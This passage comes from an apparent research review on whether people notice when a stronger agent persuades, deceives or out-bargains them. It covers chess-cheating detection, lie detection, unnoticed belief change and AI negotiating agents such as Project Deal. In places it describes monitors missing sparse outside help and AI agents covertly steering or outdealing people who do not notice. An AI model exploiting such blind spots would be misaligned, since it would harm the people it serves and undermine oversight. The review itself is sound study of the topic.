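The critique therefore weakens the claim that poor performers are *especially* blind to their own ability, but it doesn't show that they can judge it. Gaze's fictional people know nothing about how they did, and the logic students knew little more. The bottom quarter of students thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly and the top quarter thought 14.0, when the real figures were 9.6 and 16.9. Whether this ignorance is peculiar to weak reasoners or common to everybody matters little to someone facing a stronger agent.

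Gaze also has more direct evidence that weak students know how they are doing. Ed Nuhfer and his team gave students 25 questions on scientific literacy and asked them to mark each answer "nailed it", "not sure" or "no idea". In the bottom quarter, only 16.5% of students significantly overestimated their score, and 3.9% significantly underestimated it. Students may find it easier to judge an answer they have just given than to guess their rank among classmates they know very little about.

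Regression can't explain one of Kruger and Dunning's results. After the card puzzles, they gave a random half of the students a short lesson on how to solve such problems, and the other half an unrelated task. All the students then marked each of their earlier answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson marked 9.3 of their 10 answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The lesson also cut their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the estimate among those who hadn't taken it rose from 5.8 to 6.3.

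Students were assigned to the lesson at random, so the lesson must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that ignorance of the method had kept these students from seeing their errors. It is also an easier case than most, because few subjects have a single trick that a person can learn in ten minutes. All ten puzzles had the same logical form and these students had got almost all of them wrong, so anyone who learned the method could mark every answer wrong and be nearly perfect.

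### Looking at better work

People might discover their own limits by seeing what a more skilled person does. Kruger and Dunning tested this by inviting back the students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters on the grammar test a few weeks earlier. Each student graded five other students' tests, after hearing that these reflected the full range of scores. They then looked at their own test again and re-rated themselves.

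The weaker students graded less accurately, misjudging each test by about 3.5 questions on average, compared with about 1.8 for the stronger students. The correlation between the grades students gave and the real scores was 0.37 for the weaker students and 0.66 for the stronger ones. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, then with these correlations a weaker student comparing two tests would pick the better one about 62% of the time, and a stronger student about 73%. The weaker students could therefore recognise skill to some extent, but after seeing work that was mostly better than their own, they left their self-ratings about the same or slightly higher. The stronger students raised theirs after learning that their classmates knew less than they had assumed.

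Only 36 students took part in that study, so the exact figures are uncertain. An experiment with the word game Boggle gave a different result. Dunning reports that he and Deanna Caputo asked people to find as many words as they could in grids of letters. On average, the players thought they had missed 18 words but had missed 154, and their guesses bore no relation to the real numbers. Once they saw the full list of words, they lowered their opinion of their own ability, and in a follow-up study players bet less money on beating another student after seeing the list.

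A likely reason for the difference is that a missed word is easy to recognise. Anyone who sees "knife" spelled out in the grid knows that it counts, whereas a person who doesn't know a rule of grammar can read a correct sentence and still think it is wrong. Another possible reason is that the experimenters told the Boggle players that the list was correct, while nobody told the grammar students which answers were right.

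The Boggle players did not know what they had missed until someone showed them. In much the same way, a judge who hears only the evidence that a stronger agent selected does not know what was left out.

### The Cassandra quandary

The grammar study can't show whether it is harder to recognise skill above one's own level than skill below it. The strong students mostly graded tests worse than their own, and the weak students mostly graded better ones. The difference between the two groups could come from whether the tests were better or worse than the grader's own, or from the weak students being worse at grading in general.

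Recognising skill greater than one's own is probably harder than recognising lesser skill, because people may judge others' answers by their own. Suppose a student has 15 of 20 answers right and grades her classmates by how many of their answers match hers. She would give herself 20. A classmate who got everything right disagrees with her on five questions, so she gives him 15. Another classmate, who got only five right, receives at most 10. She correctly ranks the weaker classmate below herself, but she also ranks the perfect one below herself, because no one can score higher than she does by this method. Real graders are less rigid, since a good answer sometimes makes people realise their own mistake.

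David Dunning and Jeremy Cone claim that people identify those who know less than they do more easily than those who know more. They called this the Cassandra quandary, after the Trojan prophet whose true warnings nobody believed. They don't appear to have published a paper that sets out the tests, so this specific claim deserves less weight than the grammar and puzzle results. In a later review, *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), Dunning concludes more broadly that most people fail to recognise genius in others and superior ideas. He adds that relying on the wisdom of crowds can mislead an organisation if too few members can identify the best idea. A panel of weak judges could fail in the same way.

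### Confidence and credentials as guides

Someone who can't check the answers has to rely on signs of skill, such as confidence, fluency or credentials. Kruger and Dunning's data give some idea of how far to trust confidence. In the logic study, students' self-assessments correlated with their scores at 0.05 to 0.19. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, an outsider who picked the more confident of two students would get the better one only 52% to 56% of the time. In the grammar study, students' estimates of how many questions they had got right correlated with their actual scores at 0.54, so picking the student with the higher estimate would work about 68% of the time.

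Professional training doesn't make confidence reliable either. Dunning describes a study by Barnsley and colleagues in which tutors watched student interns carry out common clinical procedures. Every intern felt able to teach others how to draw blood, but only 10% of the tutors agreed. The tutors judged that nearly half of the interns still needed supervision. Since all the interns were confident, a patient could not have used their confidence to tell which ones were competent.

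All of these people told researchers what they honestly thought. A stronger agent that wants to win an argument can show whatever confidence works best, so its confidence should be an even worse guide.

Chess ratings are an unusually good credential because they depend only on results. The Elo system awards points for wins and deducts them for losses, and the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. Players also get constant feedback on their own strength, which students in a psychology experiment do not.

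Even so, players overrate themselves. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players with an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience. On average, they put their true ability 89 points above their rating. A player who is wrong by that much will score about 37% against opponents he considers his equals. Some of the players may have been right, since ratings lag behind when a player is improving quickly. But the average error is modest compared with the Cornell students' errors, which suggests that regular scored results help people judge their own strength.

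### Chess opponents with hidden help

Chess engines now play far better than any person, so a player who secretly consults one is a stronger agent than he appears. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, has run two experiments on whether people notice. *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, by his student Jordan von Hippel, describes how the experiments worked.

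The first was an online tournament in which eight players met each other twice, for a total of 56 games. Before a game, the organisers told some players that they would receive engine suggestions at critical moments. Afterwards, players could accuse any opponent of having had this help. A player gained a point for a correct accusation and lost a point for a false one, and a cheater who was accused lost 1.5 points. Prize money depended on points, so players had good reason to look for cheaters and to avoid careless accusations.

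Smerdon discussed the results on a podcast, which Pedro Pinhata summarised for Chess.com in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. Players were right 69% of the time, which Smerdon compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But that figure includes the times players correctly chose not to accuse an honest opponent. According to Smerdon's slides from a 2024 talk, players identified 30% of the cheaters and cleared 83% of the honest opponents.

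With two players in each of 56 games, there were 112 opponents to judge. The percentages fit only if 30 of them were cheating. Players caught nine of the cheaters and wrongly accused 14 of the 82 honest opponents, so most accusations were false, including the three they felt surest about. Someone who never accused anybody would have been right 73% of the time, more often than the players were. Their suspicions still had some value, since they accused 30% of cheaters and only 17% of honest opponents.

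Neither the difference in rating nor the number of engine moves made players more suspicious, though both would have been good reasons for suspicion. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Smerdon thinks players were partly looking for someone else to blame for their own bad play. If he is right, people's feeling that they faced a superior opponent may depend more on how they played than on how the opponent did.

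The second experiment used games from this tournament in an online survey. Each participant saw seven games, about half of them with cheating, and judged whether a particular player had received help. They could see the players' approximate ratings, the time spent on each move and an engine's evaluation of the position throughout the game. The more than 4,000 participants with verified ratings were right about 54% of the time. Stronger players did somewhat better, although Fabiano Caruana, one of the best players in the world, got three out of seven. Experience mattered more than strength, but even people who had played for over ten years were right only 58% of the time.

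When von Hippel described the survey, 45 of its more than 10,000 participants had judged all seven games correctly. If 10,000 people had guessed by flipping coins, about 78 would have done so, so a perfect score doesn't prove a talent for catching cheats. The participants weren't necessarily worse than chance, because some may not have finished, and a few games that misled nearly everyone would make perfect scores rare.

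Caruana's rating is excellent evidence that he can find good moves, but his score shows that it is weak evidence that he can tell where someone else's good moves came from. Smerdon says that a few very strong players significantly overestimate their ability at this task. The survey asked for a confidence rating on every game, which would allow a proper measure of calibration, but Smerdon and von Hippel don't appear to have published the full results in a research paper yet.

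Outside help is hard to recognise partly because a few good moves are weak evidence of it. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) tested a statistical monitor against a modelled cheater who consulted an engine only in the most complex positions. When the engine supplied half of the cheater's moves, an assisted game looked more suspicious than an honest one 78% of the time. Over a whole match, the monitor almost always detected a cheater who used the engine for a third of his moves, but one who used it for only a handful was very hard to detect. Smerdon's participants saw single games with occasional help, so even an ideal observer might not have done much better.

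Smerdon's players knew that some opponents would have help, but Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, did not tell their 24 strong Spanish players this. They paired the players at random for two-game matches. Some played unaided, some could use an engine throughout, and some could consult one three times. In interviews straight after the match, only one unaided player suspected that his opponent had used an engine. The others assumed that everyone in a university study would be playing under the same conditions. Players who had an engine made the same assumption, so they were more likely to suspect that their opponents had one too.

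These findings are preliminary, and some of the unaided players may have faced unaided opponents. Still, the findings suggest that people's expectations matter at least as much as what happens on the board. The players said they grew suspicious when an opponent made incomprehensible moves, varied in strength or used time erratically. These are signs that the opponent isn't playing like a person, so a stronger agent with a natural style wouldn't show them.

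### Losing an argument without knowing it

A person losing an argument may have no sign of it, whereas a chess player who doesn't realise that his opponent is using an engine can still see that he is losing. Most research on recognising skill uses written tests or games, where nobody is trying to change the person's mind. College debating is closer to a real argument. Dunning reports a study by Ehrlinger and colleagues at a regional tournament, in which debaters in the bottom quarter thought they were winning nearly 60% of their preliminary matches but actually won 22%.

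The statistical critique also applies here. A debater who was not overconfident but had no idea how the judges had voted would guess 50%, so selecting the losers afterwards could account for 28 points of the 38-point gap, and general optimism for the other 10. But that would mean these debaters learned very little about who was winning from listening to stronger opponents in match after match.

The debaters may have recognised some of their opponents' arguments as better and misjudged only how the judges would vote. College debaters also normally argue for whichever side they are given, so the study can't show whether losing changed their beliefs, or whether they would have noticed such a change.

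## Studies of whether people notice lies and changes in their own beliefs

To find out whether an argument changed someone's mind without their noticing, a researcher needs a record of what they thought beforehand. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked American high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of sending children by bus to schools outside their neighbourhoods so that black and white pupils would learn together. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the rest of the study.

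A week or two later, the researchers invited students to discuss busing in groups of four. Three members of each group agreed about busing. The fourth was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared persuasive arguments for the other side. After the discussion, students who had opposed busing were much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it were against it.

Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and said they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. Students in a comparison group remembered their opinions accurately, but those who had been through the discussion did not. On average, the former supporters of busing remembered having opposed it, and remembered stronger opposition than the original opponents did. No student said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of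 the issues or given them more support for what they already thought.

Few experiments come closer to an argument with a stronger agent, since the students faced a live opponent who was much better prepared. Some of them may have been embarrassed to admit that another teenager had changed their minds, although the warning about checking gave them a reason to be honest. There is also no established right answer on busing, so the experiment measures only whether students noticed that they had been influenced.

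### How much of a change people remember

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) measured the effect more precisely, using written arguments. Early in the semester, psychology students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). Between 7 and 11 weeks later, 128 students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9 were randomly assigned to read a text of about 1,900 words on the research that argued either for or against spanking. Afterwards they rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to circle their original rating.

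In a second experiment, 117 students read the text on paper as if they were studying for an exam, and they could take notes. In the table, Wolfe and Williams reversed the ratings of students who believed in spanking, so a low number always means a firm original view and 5 means unsure. The last two columns can be calculated from the first three.

| Experiment and text | First rating | Rating after reading | First rating as recalled | Actual change | Remembered change |
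|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, text against the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| 1, text for the student's view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 2, text against the student's view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| 2, text for the student's view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Students who read a text against their view moved by almost 1.8 points but remembered moving by 0.44, about a quarter of that. Some of the movement was regression to the mean, because Wolfe and Williams had picked students with answers near the ends of the scale. Subtracting the shift among students who read a text they agreed with removes this effect. The opposing text then accounts for a shift of about 1.4 points, and readers remembered roughly a third of it.

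These effects are large by the usual standards of psychology. Wolfe and Williams report them as partial eta squared, the share of the variation an effect accounts for once other factors are set aside. A value of 0.14 counts as large. For the change in belief among readers of an opposing text, it was 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second. For the error in their recall, it was 0.27 in the second experiment. The first experiment's figure for recall is less reliable because the paper prints the same test statistic there as for the change in belief, probably by mistake, so the averages in the table are a safer guide.

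Reading carefully didn't seem to help students report their old beliefs accurately. Those who were better at recognising sentences from the text, answering questions about it or listing its evidence were no more accurate. The first experiment's questions were so hard that most students did poorly, which might have hidden a link, but the second experiment used a different test and also found no link.

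Wolfe and Williams also found that the students whose beliefs changed most were the worst at recalling their earlier beliefs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures depend on the same first rating. If a student carelessly circled 1 when she meant 3, she will later appear both to have changed her mind and to have misremembered. The differences between the groups don't have this problem, since carelessness should be equally common whichever text people read.

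The students probably didn't care much about the subject. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking partly because few undergraduates have children or know the research. Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, cautions that the results might differ for deeply held beliefs. That seems likely, but people often consult someone more knowledgeable on subjects where they don't have strong opinions.

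### Working out the past from the present

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people mostly work out their old opinions rather than remember them. They start from what they think now, then consider whether they are likely to have thought something different before. For most opinions, they assume they haven't changed. Someone who now rates spanking at 4 therefore guesses that she used to rate it at about 4. This guess is right whenever her opinion has stayed the same, which would explain why Goethals and Reckman's comparison group did so well.

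On this theory, people who expect to have changed should make the opposite mistake and overestimate the change. Ross and Michael Conway tested this in 1984 with a study skills course that did little for its students. After the course, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had said at the time, and so believed that they had improved. A person who consults an adviser to learn something might similarly overestimate how much they learned.

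The students in these experiments might instead have known that their beliefs had changed and hidden it to look consistent. *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* (Hessler, Simon and colleagues, 2014), a student research project supervised by Wolfe and Williams, tested this with texts about whether television violence causes real violence. All the students read a text that opposed their own view. One group then stated their current belief before recalling their old one, as in the earlier experiments. Another group recalled their old belief first, so they had no newly stated belief to match. Their recall was no better. It was off by 1.98 points on average, compared with 1.47 in the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

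An experimenter reminded a third group of their original answer just before they gave their new one. This group reported a change of 1.72 points, compared with 2.51 and 2.73 in the other two. So a desire for consistency may well affect what people say when reminded of their old opinion. Hessler and colleagues point out that the reminder might also have been extra information that the students found hard to ignore. Either way, showing people a record of their starting opinion can make an argument less effective, whether or not the argument is good.

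Ross's theory also explains why it's a bad idea to ask people "Did this change your mind?" To answer, they have to compare their current opinion with a memory of their old one, which they may have reconstructed from the current one. They can therefore overestimate or underestimate the change. In well-known studies, people read mixed evidence on a controversial issue and then say that their views have become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams note that this hardening mostly appears when researchers ask people how much they changed, and tends to disappear when researchers compare ratings taken before and after.

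People can also be wrong about where an idea came from. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment from 1931 in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically saw within 45 seconds that they could tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When Maier asked how they had thought of it, most said something like "It just dawned on me". Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a hint he knew to be useless, and all of them said that it had helped and the real one had not.

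Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who try to say what influenced them are mostly guessing at a plausible cause. They expect such guesses to be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as an opponent arguing across a table is. Goethals and Reckman's students could easily have named the opponent as the cause if they had known their views had changed.

The delay in these experiments probably makes people look less aware than they would be in a single conversation. The students had last stated their opinions a week or more before they encountered the argument. A judge who writes down new odds after every round, as the judge of "Jupiter's Joke" did, doesn't need to remember earlier opinions, but most people who argue or take advice keep no such record.

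### Feeling harder to fool than other people

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Many surveys have since found the same pattern with advertising, political messages and much else. Any one person who thinks this may be right, but most people can't be much less influenced than the average person like them.

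The pattern alone doesn't show whether people underestimate their own susceptibility or overestimate everyone else's. Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton tested both possibilities in *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories* (2008). Some students read popular conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana, then rated their own and their classmates' agreement with them and estimated what both would have been before reading. A separate group rated the same statements without reading anything. The readers accurately judged how much the material would sway their classmates but underestimated how much it had swayed their own views. The result is encouraging in that people seem to have a reasonable idea of how persuasion works, though they go wrong when they exempt themselves from it.

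In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tried to correct people's belief that they are invulnerable to persuasion. They taught students to distinguish advertisements that cite a real authority from those that use a fake one, such as a model dressed as an expert. After the lesson, the students found the fake-authority advertisements less persuasive and the genuine ones more persuasive. The effect carried over to advertisements they hadn't seen before, lasted beyond the first session and appeared outside the laboratory.

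The lesson worked best when the students were first shown that they had been fooled. The researchers showed them an advertisement with a fake authority, asked how convincing it was, and then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had fallen for it. Just telling students that they were vulnerable was less effective, perhaps because they thought the warning was about other people. *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement* (Coutinho and Sagarin, 2007) later applied the idea to false claims that a product is about to run out.

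Scott Alexander's policy of ignoring clever arguments protects people from bad arguments but also makes them reject good ones. Sagarin's students avoided this problem, since they became more open to legitimate appeals. But they had learned to look for a specific flaw that anyone can check once they think of it. It is much easier to tell whether the man in the white coat is a doctor than whether a run of accurate quotations gives a fair picture of a story. A judge would need a comparable sign of bad reasoning, and the work on obfuscated arguments suggests there may not always be one.

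People resist persuasion more when they know it is coming. Jonathan Freedman and David Sears showed this in 1965 with a talk arguing that teenagers shouldn't be allowed to drive. High school students who learned the topic ten minutes ahead changed their minds less than those who learned it just before the talk began. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the results of many such experiments in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) and also found that warnings made people harder to persuade.

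The usual explanation is that a warning gives people time to think of counterarguments. If so, warnings should help most on subjects people know something about, as teenagers do about driving. The instructions for Wolfe and Williams's students also included a warning that the text would present evidence on one side of the issue. The students' beliefs still moved by almost 1.8 points, and they still forgot most of that change. Somebody who faces a stronger agent on an unfamiliar subject is in a position closer to that of these students, and may have few counterarguments to prepare.

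### Catching lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch or listen to short statements, some true and some false, and say which are which. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had to decide on the spot without training or special aids. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

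Most of these experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalysed Bond and DePaulo's data to take account of this, because people's tendency to believe what they hear affects their accuracy differently when the proportion of lies changes. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and judges recognise lies and truths at the same rates as before. Their overall accuracy will rise to about 60%, but only 47 of the 398 statements they call lies will be lies. An accusation therefore raises the chance that a statement is a lie only from 10% to about 12%.

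People's confidence in their judgments about whether someone is lying is almost unrelated to their accuracy. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' accuracy and their confidence, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If both follow a bell curve, the more confident of two judges would be the more accurate one about 51% of the time. Police officers and other professionals don't seem to be much better than students at detecting lies.

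The correlation of 0.04 compares judges with one another, so it doesn't directly measure whether judges notice their own errors. DePaulo and colleagues found that judges were more confident when they judged a statement true, whether or not it was. This is bad for someone facing a skilled liar, because people feel surer when they accept a lie than when they catch one. Judges were also somewhat more confident when the statement really was true, so their confidence may have been a slight clue to whether they were hearing the truth.

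A later analysis, *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, combined 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged statements by children, and did find a small positive correlation between confidence and accuracy. But the adults were no better at the task itself. They were right 54% of the time and recognised 47.5% of the lies. These low scores are discouraging because people will presumably meet more skilled liars than children.

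A likely reason for these results is that liars behave much like honest people. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared the signs people rely on with the signs liars actually give. It concluded that this similarity is the main obstacle to catching lies, so teaching people better signs would not help much. Across the studies, people's judgments that someone was lying correlated strongly (0.59) with the impression that the speaker was incompetent. A stronger agent will usually seem competent, so people who judge by this impression will tend to think it honest.

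People catch more lies when they have evidence beyond the statement itself and how the speaker delivers it. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked students to describe a lie they had discovered. Most had found out afterwards, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly any had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. The study covered only lies that were discovered, so it can't show how many went undetected. But it suggests that the standard experiment, which gives people only a short statement to judge, underestimates how well they detect lies when they can check.

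The 54% figure therefore doesn't apply to a long argument over a document. The judges in the New York debates, for example, had verified quotations and an opponent ready to expose any lie. But a stronger agent can mislead even a judge who catches every lie, because it can do so using only true statements. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could do this when the judge was wrong about his strategy.

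## Negotiations and games, where the loss can be counted

The experiments on busing and spanking couldn't show whether anyone was worse off for changing their mind. In bargaining, the loss is a sum of money. An experimenter who knows the most a buyer would have paid can work out how much more the seller could have got, and compare that with what the seller believes. Similarly, a player who follows bad advice in a game may lose.

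### How negotiators judge their own deals

Suppose a seller would sell a guitar for $60 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $100. Researchers call the $40 between these limits the bargaining zone. At a price of $75, the seller gets $15 of it and the buyer gets $25. But neither knows the other's limit. If the seller guesses that the buyer would have stopped at $80, she will think she got $15 out of $20, or three-quarters of the gains, when she got three-eighths.

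Three studies in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* found that negotiators consistently make this mistake. The paper's explanation is that they mostly discover errors in one direction. A seller who overestimates the buyer's limit at $120 may ask for $110, and the buyer's refusal will correct her. A seller who underestimates it at $80 never asks for more than that, so nothing the buyer does contradicts her. Even if sellers' guesses start out right on average, they will end up too low.

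This can happen without any skill or dishonesty by the buyer, and the seller may never find out, because the buyer has no reason to mention the $100 afterwards. Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004), in *What makes negotiators happy*, note that negotiators often have no objective measure of how well they did, and found that their satisfaction depends partly on what others in a similar situation paid. Comparing with others is a sensible substitute, but it fails if they also faced a stronger negotiator and overpaid by the same amount.

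A skilled negotiator can even make a counterpart happier while taking more from them. *Win-Win in Distributive Negotiations* reports four experiments on offers that came with a question such as "How does my offer compare to your minimum price?" People who heard the question made counteroffers that were better for the other side, yet felt more satisfied. If a guitar seller's minimum is $60, the question draws her attention to that figure, so her next demand moves closer to it and almost any offer looks good by comparison.

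Lies about what one wants can have a similar effect. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), give the example of a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. She values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. In a fair deal, he would take the oranges and one apple, and each would get $20 worth of fruit. Instead she claims to like all fruit equally, as he does, and suggests that she take the apples and he take the oranges. He thinks they have $15 worth each, but she has $30 worth, and her lie has cost him $5.

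To test whether people would fall for this, the researchers asked 75 people to imagine themselves in such a negotiation. Everyone read a dialogue that ended in the same offer, but the opponent's statements about their own preferences varied. When the opponent lied, 88% of people accepted the offer, compared with 58% when the opponent was honest. They also rated the liar's offer as fairer, at 3.73 out of 5 compared with 2.81. People who heard the truth could see that the opponent was keeping most of the gains, and many rejected the offer. The study was small and the negotiation hypothetical, but it shows people judging an offer by what they think the other side is getting, which the other side can hide.

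Gratch and colleagues also suggest a way to catch the lie. The man can propose the reverse deal, in which he takes the apples and she takes the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. He doesn't need to be as clever as she is to use this check, but he won't think of it unless he already suspects something.

Satisfaction with a negotiation still has some value. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated twice. Those who felt better about the first round did better financially in the second, even after the researchers accounted for their first-round results. But good feelings are a poor guide to choosing whom to deal with. People who felt good about the first round wanted to face the same counterpart again, and how well they had actually done did not affect this preference. Similarly, *What do people value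 when they negotiate* found that people's feelings about a negotiation predicted their later decisions better than the economic outcome did. Someone who loses to a pleasant, stronger negotiator may therefore choose to negotiate with that person again.

### Project Deal

People may find it even harder to judge a deal when somebody else negotiates it for them. In December 2025, Anthropic held a week-long market in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and it posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a messaging app without consulting anyone. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

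Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants didn't know that the models differed, or which of the four markets would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

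Before revealing this, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked for their opinions. The table compares having an Opus agent with having a Haiku agent. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
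| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of deals, from 1 to 7 | 4.05, against 4.06 | – |
| Which market people ranked higher | 17 chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku | 0.345 |

The median price was $12, so these differences are large in proportion. People in the real market made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so having a Haiku agent would cost someone about $14. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who did this.

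Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent got worse deals but didn't seem to notice. The evidence for the price differences is fairly convincing because people were randomly assigned a model, but the evidence that they failed to notice is weaker. Anthropic cautions that the price figures may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

The ranking covers only the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of them had preferred their Opus market. If 61% of all people preferred the market in which they had the stronger agent, the share Anthropic observed, a study of 28 people would still find no statistically significant preference about five times out of six. The satisfaction ratings are similarly imprecise and are compatible with anything from a slight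 drop to an increase of about 0.7 points.

The fairness scale has a different problem. It ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. If the ends stood for the seller and the buyer, a Haiku user who noticed a bad deal would rate it on one side of 4 after selling too cheaply and on the other side after paying too much. The average could be close to 4 even if people had noticed every bad deal.

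Participants may also have cared more about what they got than what they paid. The four markets gave them different bundles of goods, and someone who wanted a particular book might reasonably prefer the bundle that included it, even for $3 more. But they could notice a difference much more easily than a normal customer, who would see one result instead of four. Because they took no part in the haggling, the experiment tested only whether people can recognise a loss from the results, not whether they would notice a stronger opponent in conversation.

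*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also reports large differences in how good a deal different models get for their users. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, which quotes the paper's co-author Jiaxin Pei, weaker sellers can lose up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents. In one example, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but his agent negotiated a $1,000 phone down to $900.

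However, a more capable model doesn't always get a larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain negotiations and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as a buyer, agreed to more balanced deals than the older and much weaker GPT-4o-mini. When there was more money to divide, the weaker model made significantly more profit for its user. A company that assumed the newer model bargained better would have chosen the wrong one, and might not have found out unless it tried both.

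### People bargaining directly with AI

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether people bargain with AI much as they do with one another. AI was also not always the stronger side. In the trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), groups of people and groups of AI agents achieved similar total gains, but the AI agents made cautious proposals and accepted most offers, while people tried to be fair.

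Some people seem to dislike deals in which an AI gets the better of them. In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which business students or professional negotiators played a supplier and a ChatGPT-based chatbot played the buyer. The chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when told to be competitive than when told to be collaborative. Suppliers who faced the competitive chatbot were less satisfied with the outcome, trusted the chatbot less and were less keen to deal with it again.

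This is the best evidence here that people notice when they are losing to an AI, but the suppliers may have been reacting to the competitive chatbot's pushiness instead. They answered it with insistent and intimidating language of their own. Chatbots can stay friendly while covertly steering shoppers, and a stronger agent that stayed friendly would not give people this cue.

Friendliness and hard bargaining are compatible, at least for AI. Vaccaro and Curhan describe a competition in which AI agents negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. People rarely manage to be very warm and very dominant at once, even when told to, but AI agents can keep it up indefinitely. It is still unclear whether people would find such an agent skilful or just unnatural.

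Companies already use AI to bargain with people. In 2021 Walmart let a chatbot negotiate with 89 suppliers in Canada. It reached agreement with 64% of them and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%, according to *Chatbot Negotiations* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. The suppliers didn't necessarily lose, since the chatbot could offer them better contract terms or chances to grow.

People's impressions of how they did can also be too pessimistic. When the AI was more open about its reasoning in some of the bargaining scenarios in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a language model rated both goal achievement and the AI's truthfulness higher, but participants rated both lower. The language model's ratings aren't a perfect standard, but if they are roughly right, seeing the AI's strategy made people feel they were losing when they weren't.

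In one game, people lost money by not listening to a stronger agent. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. Everyone played one game with an AI adviser that suggested trades, one with a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and one with a delegate that could trade for them. All three used the same AI, which trades better than people in this game.

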